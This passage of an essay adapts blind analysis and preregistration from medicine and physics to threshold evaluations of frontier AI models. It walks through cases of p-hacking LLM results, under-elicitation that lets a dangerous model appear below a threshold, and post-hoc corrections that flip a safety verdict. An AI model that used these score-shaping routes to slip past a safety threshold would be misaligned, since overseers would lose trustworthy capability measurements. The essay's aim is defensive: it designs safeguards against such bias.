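Medicine relies heavily on preregistration. Klein and Roodman note that some researchers had decided whether to publish a drug trial based on its outcome, and might repeat a trial until it gave the result they wanted. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now requires researchers to register a trial before it begins. Registration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, which researchers could still do under blinding alone.

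The drawback of freezing the plan is rigidity. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles summary of a paper by Gilles Dutilh, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, explains that a preregistered analysis counts as a real test only if researchers carry it out mechanically. Changing the method to suit an unexpected feature of the data counts against them as much as changing it to get a better result.

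Their alternative needs two people, a data manager and an analyst. Suppose they are studying how pupils' IQ relates to their mathematics scores at several schools. The data manager shuffles the mathematics scores among the pupils. The analyst can still look for odd values and choose a suitable statistical model, but any link between IQ and mathematics in the shuffled data is due to chance. Once the analyst has settled on a method, the data manager restores the true order.

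In their 2015 essay, MacCoun and Perlmutter recommended blind analysis but wanted researchers to test how well blind analysis and preregistration each work. Sarafoglou and colleagues ran such a test in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023). They had 120 teams answer the same research questions with the same data, with 61 teams preregistering their analysis and 59 developing it on an altered version of the data.

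The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and, when they did, in fewer respects. The results were about 71 times as probable if blinding reduces such departures as if it does not (a Bayes factor of 71.4). The researchers had also expected blinding to save time, but they found strong evidence that the two methods took about equally long (a Bayes factor of 13.2).

The experiment compared how well teams kept to their plans, not how biased their answers were. The blinded teams had worked with a version of the data before settling their plans, so they had less reason to change them later. The result is still useful for AI evaluators, who can rarely foresee how a new model will fail. If they preregister every detail, they may have to break the plan in the first week.

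Evidence that preregistration improves results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 psychology studies with a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result is a reason to doubt that registering a plan is enough, particularly if the plan is vague or nobody checks whether the researchers followed it.

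Researchers can combine the two methods, as STAR in effect did when it fixed its procedure before taking data but let analysts choose their cuts on disguised data. The natural way to divide a threshold evaluation is to preregister whatever evaluators can settle without seeing the model, such as the threshold and how to treat cheating, and then to work blind on whatever depends on the model's behaviour, mainly the prompts and tools.

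Blinding may also help two parties who distrust each other. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) suggests using it when one team repeats another's study. Both teams can inspect the altered data and argue about outliers before either knows whether the effect replicated. A developer and an outside evaluator could likewise agree on which tasks are broken before either sees the model's score.

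### What current guidance asks of AI evaluators

In the glossary of its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Evaluators should document, review and approve their experiments, and approve draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting a report with the scores left blank makes them decide what they would conclude from a low or a high score, and whether either would change anyone's decision.

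The network's advice on elicitation limits how detailed such a plan can be. The network expects evaluators to try out prompts and settings on a tuning set once they have the model, so they can't register the final prompt in advance, only how they will search for it and when they will stop.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, before they collect data. In the last phase, they publish or file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Both documents can be private, which matters for tests whose details could help someone build a weapon.

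Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, but they also criticise the largest developers. They write that recent system cards include very little about why the developer chose the benchmarks it reports or whether it ran others and left them out. A registered plan would let readers check for omitted benchmarks. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute already uses preregistration and has said that it speeds up the work while maintaining quality.

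PREP-Eval makes changes to the plan visible, but evaluators can see the results when they make them. They run pilot tests after registering and may adjust the protocol. They may also adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, if they record what they did. A reader will then know that an evaluator changed the rule on refusals halfway through, but not whether the evaluator would have done so if the score had been different. If a hidden offset were added to the scores during those phases, the reader could tell, because the evaluator would not have known the true score when changing the rule.

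A registered rule can be very specific. In a small study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked three leading models to work out the laws of imaginary worlds. Zhang locked the preregistrations and used two AI graders. If the graders disagreed on more than 25 per cent of a round, a person settled the verdict. Zhang also found that graders who were reliable for one imaginary world were not necessarily reliable for another, so evaluators who freeze a grader should check it on the kind of task they will use it for.

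### Committing before the next model exists

Preregistration works in a drug trial because the patients have not yet taken the drug. But a released language model is always available, so a researcher can run an experiment many times, pick the version that gives the desired answer, and then register that version as the plan. To avoid this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on existing models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first of these to be released.

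They want to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result looks statistically significant. They tested their protocol on two tasks where the desired effect did not exist. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so presumably AI wrote none of them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

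The researchers used 11 configurations, which varied the wording of the prompt, the examples in it, the randomness of the model's answers, and whether the model judged items one at a time or ten at a time. Some prompts nudged the model towards the desired answer. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day in at least 53 per cent of the diary pairs.

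They ran the configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each successful hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released that gave usable answers.

| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2–83.7% |
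| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | 42–99.6% |

The last row comes from a study in which they followed their own advice. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model to appear was xAI's Grok 4.20. Only one of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few to give a precise rate, but the result is consistent with the larger samples.

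The researchers also tested ways to get around the protocol. If someone registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, at least 60 per cent of the hacks still failed. If they restricted the study to one company's models, at least half failed, although some of those samples were very small.

Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough on its own. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, and someone free to search the configurations would have found it. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

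The failure rates are easier to interpret alongside the overall rate of false results across configurations. In the published results for the peer-review task, 23 of 197 usable combinations of model and configuration (12 per cent) were hacks. After a successful hack, the next model was hacked 26 per cent of the time, so some manipulation carried over. On the food diaries the corresponding figures were 24 and 27 per cent, so a past success was almost no help in predicting whether the next model would be hacked.

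Many of the diary hacks may have been little more than luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 31 per cent chance of landing heads at least 53 times. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold deliberately, to detect small shifts, and acknowledge that a conventional significance test would require 59. Their evidence also comes from only two tasks, each with two possible answers.

A researcher could privately register many configurations and later reveal only the one that worked, a weakness that matters more for AI developers than for academics. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another site, the Open Science Framework, makes plans public after a set period. A developer that keeps its plans private for security reasons would need an outside body to hold and count them.

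### When honest elicitation does not carry over

This protocol has a serious drawback for threshold evaluations, where it could hide a real ability and make a dangerous model look safe. It works because a configuration that suits one model often fails on the next, which is how it removed a false effect in the studies by Thomas and colleagues. But good elicitation may also fail to carry over from one model to the next.

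Suppose the threshold is 53. On the old model, weeks of elicitation raised the score from 40 to 50. The new model scores 46 with a standard set-up. If all ten points carry over, the new model will score 56 with the frozen set-up and cross the threshold. If only three points carry over, it will score 49. In that case, evaluators who ran only the frozen set-up would report that the model was safely below the threshold, and nobody could accuse them of manipulating the result.

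Thomas and colleagues checked whether their protocol hides real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did in a repeat measurement. But they added the effects to the diaries, which the prompts only had to get a model to read. Elicitation tries to change how well a model performs, so this test is weak evidence on whether the gains carry over to the next model.

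Less reassuringly, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave them no usable results on either task with any of the 11 configurations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave none on the food diaries. Thomas and colleagues could exclude such cases and move on to a later model, but threshold evaluators have to assess the model they are given, so they would need to find settings that work.

Evaluators could freeze the search for a set-up instead of the set-up itself. Before the model arrives, they would register how much elicitation they will do, which techniques they will try and what will make them stop. When it arrives, they would first run the best set-up from the previous model unchanged. Then they would tune on the new model with a hidden offset on the scores, and run the tuned set-up on the evaluation set. This proposal keeps the main advantage of the next-model protocol, because no one can fit the search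 rules to a model that doesn't exist yet.

Reporting scores from both the inherited set-up and fresh tuning would also show how much the inherited set-up usually underestimates a new model. If fresh tuning had added 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 points on the last five models, an evaluator with time only for the inherited set-up should expect the score to be about six points too low, and possibly twelve.

Developers would have to register their analysis plans earlier than outside evaluators. An outside evaluator may first get access to a model shortly before its release, but the developer's own staff can test snapshots throughout training. If they write the plan after seeing the snapshots' scores, they already know a good deal about the final model. The developer would need to register the plan before testing the first snapshot, or keep the snapshot scores from whoever writes the plan.

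### What to freeze, and when

Vaccaro's list of 31 choices shows how much a complete plan might have to cover. The table is a proposed minimum for a threshold evaluation, with one freeze before the model arrives and another at the end of tuning.

| What to freeze | What to write down | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which snapshot counts, who runs it, and whether its safeguards are on | Rule before arrival, exact version at the end of tuning |
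| Elicitation budget and stopping rule | Staff time, computing budget, techniques to try, and what ends the search | Before arrival |
| Prompts, tools and settings | The exact version of the code | End of tuning |
| Scoring rule | Attempts per task, treatment of refusals and cheating, and what happens when graders disagree | Before arrival |
| Exclusions | What counts as a broken task, how many reruns a crash allows, and when to abandon a run | Before arrival |
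| Margin for weak elicitation | The number of points and the evidence for it | Before arrival |
| Rule from score to decision | The threshold, how the margin and the uncertainty enter, and what the developer will do in each case | Before arrival |
| Permission to unblind | Who decides, and the earliest date | Before arrival |

A model's name alone does not identify what the evaluators tested. The International Network warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in ways that materially change its abilities. The developer may also keep training the model during the evaluation. Thomas and colleagues want the criteria for an eligible model to be precise enough that an outsider could apply them to any new release. Evaluators could apply that standard to snapshots of a model and state how much further training would require a new test.

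A budget needs a stopping rule. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the final score will depend as much on the budget as on the model. The plan should state what happens in that case, such as one extension of fixed length or a larger margin. Someone outside the developer should also review the budget in advance, because a developer that wanted a low score could get one by allowing too little time.

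Thomas and colleagues used simple rules for exclusions. They reran each unusable answer once with the same settings, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded a model's results if more than half its answers were unusable. Threshold evaluators could copy the single rerun, but dropping failures is riskier for them. If a model refuses the most dangerous tasks and the evaluators leave those out, the score will reflect only the easier ones.

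The margin may matter most when the result is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if the top of the model's 95 per cent interval plus the margin reaches 53 per cent. The model solves 40 per cent of 150 evaluation tasks, which gives an interval of about ±8 points, with its top at 47.8. With a margin of six points the total is 53.8 and the safeguards apply, but with a margin of five it is 52.8 and they do not. Either margin would be easy to defend, so an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the score could decide whether the safeguards apply.

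Evaluators could estimate the margin from rehearsals with planted abilities or from the gap between two elicitation teams' results. Neither would give an exact figure, but a rough margin that evaluators fix before seeing the score is better than a more careful one they work out after seeing it.

Finally, someone has to check that nothing changed after the freeze. The International Network already advises evaluators to record the commit hash of their code, a string of characters that identifies its exact version. A reviewer could compare the hash recorded at the freeze with the hash of the code that produced the final score, much as STAR's reviewers checked its code.

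### A threshold without a score

All of this assumes a rule for turning a score into a decision, and some thresholds have no such rule. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large speed-up in AI development caused by AI itself. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

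Five days earlier, METR had published an independent assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

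Blinding cannot work for a judgement like this. A custodian could hide a benchmark score from the forecasters, but they need to know how current models perform to predict what later ones will do. The analysis also has no final number to hide and no point at which it is complete.

That does not make the decision a bad one. A developer that waits for a measured speed-up may act too late, and here the forecast led Anthropic to declare the threshold met. But a forecast can be biased in either direction, and Anthropic might next forecast that progress will slow. It could guard against bias by registering each forecast with a date and a list of the measurements that would prove it wrong.

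## Opening the box and handling surprises

After a team gets permission to unblind and opens the box, it might find a mistake. By then the physicists know the result, so they know whether correcting the mistake would move it towards the answer they hoped for. A team can't foresee every such mistake when it freezes its plan, and physicists disagree about how much a team may change after unblinding.

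### What may change after unblinding

Klein and Roodman allow a team to change its analysis after unblinding if it describes the whole procedure in the published paper and identifies the cuts it made late. In their view, working blind does not oblige a team to publish a number that it knows is mistaken. The LUX dark-matter team followed this rule when it added two cuts after unblinding and disclosed them.

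Lyons describes a stricter, unwritten rule that nothing should change between unblinding and publication "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". The example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurs at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Real dark matter events would not all occur at that time, so a team that published them as a discovery would look foolish.

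Under the permissive rule, a team could make a dozen small corrections that all push the result the same way, and defend each one, as long as it listed them. Lyons's rule would stop most of these, because it allows a correction only when the fault is so plain that even someone who preferred the uncorrected result would agree to fix it. But it would also leave some real mistakes uncorrected, because the team could show only that they were probably mistakes.

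Junk and Lyons add that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the unblinded result without changing any step. A team that later finds an error can still correct it, but can no longer call the analysis fully blind. Chekanov (2024), in *A Note on Blind Techniques for New Physics Searches in Particle Physics*, similarly distinguishes four types of blinding. In the strictest, the team publishes whatever it finds and changes nothing. In the second, the team starts out blind but may keep checking and adjusting the analysis after seeing the result. Published papers often don't make clear how strict the blinding was, so Chekanov advises physicists to agree on a type beforehand and name it in the paper. AI evaluators could do the same, and naming the type would take only one sentence of their report.

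### When the team forgot a cut

Klein and Roodman discuss a case in which a team fixes its cuts, opens the hidden signal box and finds clear background events that a forgotten cut would have removed. They accept two responses. The team can keep the events, treat them as background and publish the resulting limit. Or it can apply the forgotten cut, but then it must also assess how the episode affects the statistics of the result.

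Suppose the box contains three events, all caused by electrical noise in one part of the detector. If the team keeps them and subtracts no background, the upper limit on the average number of signal events is 7.8 at 95 per cent confidence. If the forgotten cut removes all three, the limit falls to 3.0. Even if the cut also removes a tenth of any real signal, the limit is 3.3, so applying it late would make the experiment look more than twice as sensitive.

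The team has to show that it would have wanted this cut anyway. It could point to an earlier analysis that used the same cut, or use calibration data to measure how often the cut removes real signal events. It may not adjust a cut to reject or include individual events, so it can't set the noise limit just low enough to remove all three. Klein and Roodman prefer that experiments choose between the two responses before they open the box.

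The decision is harder when the box holds more events than expected but they look nothing like the signal. The team may interpret them as background, but Klein and Roodman warn that it is difficult to estimate how likely a single event is to be signal after opening the box. Some experiments avoid the problem with a statistical fit that weights every event by how closely it resembles signal and background.

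### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The most famous surprise after a blind analysis came from OPERA, a neutrino detector at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Physicists built it to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another, but they could also use it to time neutrinos sent from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

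CERN made the neutrinos by firing pulses of protons at a target. Each pulse lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team couldn't tell when any single neutrino was produced. It compared the shape of the proton pulses with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrino events to find the time shift that best aligned the two. It then corrected for delays in the cables and electronics at both ends.

To stay blind, the team first used delay values from 2006, which it knew were out of date. With these values the neutrinos seemed to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, and the error in that figure was far larger than any effect the physicists might have hoped for or feared. They opened the box and applied the correct delays only after the new calibrations were complete. This reduced the early arrival by 987.8 nanoseconds, to 60.7. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4,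 which made the result significant at six sigma, above the five that physicists usually require for a discovery.

OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by 25 parts in a million, which conflicted with relativity. The result also fitted badly with observations of a supernova in 1987, whose neutrinos had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. The team spent about six months on cross-checks and found no explanation. In September 2011 it published the anomaly and invited other physicists to look for the mistake.

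By November the team had also discarded about 5 per cent of the events because their earliest signal was isolated from the rest and might have been noise, which would make a neutrino seem early. The reason was sound, but such a cut can only correct errors in the direction the physicists expected. Together with other refinements, it only changed the result to 57.8 nanoseconds. CERN then sent much shorter pulses so that the team could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. This made a statistical error very unlikely, but the new measurement relied on the same clock as the old one.

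In December 2011 the team began to remeasure the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February the physicists had found the cause, a connector that was not screwed in properly. Less light got through, so the electronics registered each time signal late. The underground clock therefore lagged, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

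The team dated the fault using cosmic-ray muons that passed through OPERA and then LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The muons' apparent travel time between the detectors jumped in about August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, so the connector had been loose throughout the three years of data collection.

In a statement published in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012), CERN reported two possible errors with opposite effects. One was the cable, and the other was a clock that ran slightly fast, making the neutrinos seem later than they were. If the team had corrected only the cable, its first result would have put the neutrinos 12.5 nanoseconds behind light. Given the uncertainties, that is close enough to zero that a team looking for agreement could have stopped there. After correcting both errors, the OPERA team found that the neutrinos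 were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8. In June 2012 CERN announced that OPERA and three other Gran Sasso experiments had all measured times consistent with the speed of light.

Blinding kept the physicists from favouring calibrations that brought the neutrinos closer to the speed of light. It could not prevent the error from a loose connector, which shifted every arrival time whether or not anyone knew the result. An open analysis might have led someone to remeasure the fibre sooner, but it might also have ended as soon as the first correction produced agreement with the speed of light.

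The team could have remeasured the fibre at any time without learning the neutrinos' speed. AI evaluators could make a similar check by running a well-understood older model on the same equipment just before and just after the final run. If the older model failed tasks that it used to pass, they would know, without looking at the new model's score, that something had broken.

### Critics of blind analysis

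Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that physicists have little need for blinding. In the historical measurements that Klein and Roodman collected, the big shifts coincide with big improvements in accuracy. Golub takes this as a sign that physicists had switched to new techniques, and sees no evident experimenter's bias. Since Klein and Roodman admit that they can't prove any bias, Golub calls blinding overkill for a problem that may not exist. Blinding can also make it harder to find systematic errors and follow up unexpected events.

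Klein and Roodman also argue that nobody can estimate the size of such a bias afterwards, so their case does not depend on the history alone. Golub also leaves out the evidence from simulations such as Oser's.

Some of Golub's criticisms concern absurdities in the blind experiments themselves. The Irvine gravity group published its blind measurement even though it had since improved the analysis, and Golub concludes that it published "an analysis known to be wrong". That seems unfair, because improving a result doesn't mean the original was wrong, and the group also published the improved result. Golub's criticism of KTeV, which had to reveal its hidden sign early, is stronger, but it is only an argument against hiding more than necessary.

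Golub ends with a mentor's remark that experimental physics is really about character. Good character protects against fraud, but it protects less well against bias the experimenter doesn't notice, which is the kind that worried Dunnington.

Golub also cites Burt Richter's story of the pion decay, which an open look would have shown on the first day, as a case where blinding was a serious obstacle. But nothing in Richter's account suggests that his group was working blind. The group had been looking at delayed events, and found the signal when it switched to prompt ones. CERN found the decay in 1958, about two decades before Alvarez proposed hiding a result in the search for free quarks.

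The story is still a fair warning, because a hidden box could have had the same effect. Klein and Roodman take this risk seriously and offer prescaling as a solution.

Chekanov objects on more practical grounds that physicists apply blinding inconsistently and rarely keep to it strictly after a surprising result. A single team that opens the box and finds something extraordinary will spend weeks on further checks before publishing, and it can see how each check affects the result. If it lacks confidence in its systematic uncertainties, it may enlarge them until the discrepancy shrinks. The team can't avoid these checks in searches where the data are more precise than the predicted background, such as those with two jets. Chekanov recommends that open analyses of such data use standard selections prepared by other groups.

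Chekanov adds that no one using traditional blinding has made an unexpected discovery beyond the accepted theory in recent decades, whereas physicists found the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without it. This is weak evidence, because there may have been no such discovery to make. Chekanov also concedes that the false discoveries prevented by blinding are hard to count. Klein and Roodman partly agree with the complaint and suggest prescaling in searches for a particle of unknown mass, because physicists wouldn't know where to put the box.

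The objection about background matters for AI evaluation because evaluators have no theory that predicts the new ways a model will cheat or fail. They should expect some surprises after unblinding, even if everything before it went well.

### Six broken tasks

Suppose evaluators unblind a score and learn that the model solved 47 of 100 tasks, when the threshold is at least 50 per cent. They then read the transcripts and discover that six tasks were broken, all of which the scoring program had marked as failures. If they drop these tasks, the model has solved 47 of 94, which is exactly 50 per cent and meets the threshold.

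| Rule for broken tasks | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 47 of 100 (47%) | Below the threshold |
| Drop them | 47 of 94 (50%) | Reaches it |
| Repair them and run them again | Between 47 and 53 of 100 | Depends on the new runs |
| Count them as successes | 53 of 100 (53%) | Reaches it |

If the model has an even chance on each repaired task, it has about a 66 per cent chance of solving at least three of the six and so reaching the threshold. Repairing the tasks is probably the most accurate remedy, but evaluators could defend any of the four. If they choose one after seeing the score, they are in effect choosing the verdict. They have much less influence if the plan already specifies which remedy to use, because only one verdict can then follow.

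The evaluators still have to decide which tasks count as broken. Suppose a server never started in two of the six tasks, while the other four had ambiguous instructions. Anyone would think it foolish to blame the model for the server failure, so Lyons's rule would allow the evaluators to drop those two tasks. It would not clearly allow them to drop the other four. If they dropped only the two, the score would be 47 of 98, or 48 per cent, and the model would stay below the threshold.

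Whatever the rule, the evaluators should report both 47 and 50, describe the six faults and say that they found them after unblinding. Readers can then see that the verdict depends on six tasks and judge whether the faults were real, though this doesn't settle the verdict. They would miss a reason for concern if a developer published only the 47, and wouldn't know that someone had corrected the score after seeing it if a critic quoted only the 50.

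The evaluators also need to check the 47 successes. They found six faults among the 53 failures, or about 11 per cent. Suppose these were ambiguous instructions that made no difference to the outcome, and that they were equally common among the successes. About five of the successes would then have the same fault. If the evaluators dropped those tasks as well, the model would have solved 42 of 89, or 47 per cent, so the apparent rise to 50 per cent would have come entirely from checking only the failures.

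A fault that makes success impossible is different. Only failures can have it, so it is correct to drop only failures. But other faults, such as a leaked answer or a grader that accepts nonsense, can occur only in successes. After the evaluators drop the six broken tasks, one false success is enough to reverse the verdict, because counting it as a failure makes the score 46 of 94, or 48.9 per cent. If one success in 50 is false, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the 47 successes is false.

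The evaluators have already seen the score, so they can ask someone who hasn't to judge the faults. That person would receive the six suspect tasks mixed with a couple of dozen others, including tasks the model solved, without being told which were which. If the older model had solved the six tasks before and now failed all of them, that would also be strong evidence that the tasks were broken.

The size of the test also matters. With 100 tasks, a score of 47 has a 95 per cent interval of about ±10 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 50. If the developer's rule requires safeguards whenever the top of the interval reaches the threshold, the safeguards apply at both scores, and the six tasks don't affect the decision. Late corrections matter most when a developer compares only the score itself with a fixed threshold.

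### Should cautious corrections be easier to make?

There is a case for a rule that makes late changes easier when they raise the score. A missed danger can do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, and a developer planning a launch has more reason to look for corrections that lower the score than for ones that raise it. Under this rule, the evaluators could drop the six broken failures on their own but would need an outside reviewer's agreement to reclassify a success.

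This would protect against a developer that explains away an alarming result, but it would bias the scores. Suppose evaluators typically find three faults that lowered the score and three that raised it, each by one point. If they correct all the faults that lowered the score but only half of those that raised it, their published scores will be 1.5 points too high on average.

Junk and Lyons describe how a similar habit can cause errors in physics. Physicists who have to release a preliminary result quickly prefer to overestimate its systematic uncertainties. But when that result is later combined with others, an inflated uncertainty can make the measurement appear more sensitive to some source of error than it really is. The combination may then constrain that source too tightly and produce a total uncertainty that is too small.

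A cautious AI score could mislead in the same way. Suppose evaluators count six broken tasks as successes and publish a score of 53, although the model would have scored 50 with those tasks repaired. The next model scores 55 on the repaired test. The published scores rise by two points, but the real gain was five. Anyone using these scores to forecast when models will reach a higher threshold would predict too late a date.

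"Conservative" can also mean opposite things in the two fields. Widening the uncertainty makes a discovery harder to claim in physics, but in AI evaluation it makes a model harder to clear if the decision rule uses the top of the interval.

It might be better for evaluators to demand the same evidence for a correction in either direction, and for the developer to be cautious in how it responds. If a correction raised the score to 50, the developer would add the safeguards without waiting for anyone to confirm it. If a later correction brought the score back to 49, the safeguards would stay until an independent reviewer agreed. The published number would carry no deliberate bias. The developer might have to keep unnecessary safeguards for a few weeks, and it would need a deadline for the review so that doubt about a fault could not keep them in place indefinitely.

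### When the release date is close

These checks take time, and they often fall in the last days before a launch. If two people check each of the 100 attempts and each check takes an hour, the work takes 200 person-hours, or a week for five people. Repairs and new runs add more time. OPERA took 16 months to get from its first result in March 2011 to the corrected one in July 2012.

Physicists can usually wait because, as Junk and Lyons point out, a fact about particles remains true even if it is discovered late. An AI developer that waits may lose revenue and leave its customers with an older model, but one that releases a dangerous model too early may be unable to undo the harm, especially if it has published the weights.

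A deadline can also bias the checking. If the evaluators run out of time, they will report 50 if they started with the failures, or 46 if they started with the successes and found one that was false. They can avoid this by checking attempts in random order, so that failures and successes are equally likely to be checked. If they finish only 40 of the 100, they can still estimate how many faults remain in the rest.

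The developer could also borrow the physicists' distinction between preliminary and final results. At CDF, a large experiment at Fermilab, physicists could present a result at conferences after an internal review, but had to label it preliminary. The full review for publication could take several more months or years. A developer could likewise release a model on a preliminary score, as long as it kept the stronger safeguards until the checks were complete. This would work for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still restrict access, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

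Evaluators can do much of the checking before unblinding, when it is less likely to be biased, as physicists did in the experiments that Klein and Roodman reviewed. If evaluators have already run every task on an older model, they should find fewer broken tasks after unblinding. The plan could reserve a fixed period between unblinding and release, such as two weeks, for the remaining checks, and the developer could wait until that period ends to announce a launch date.
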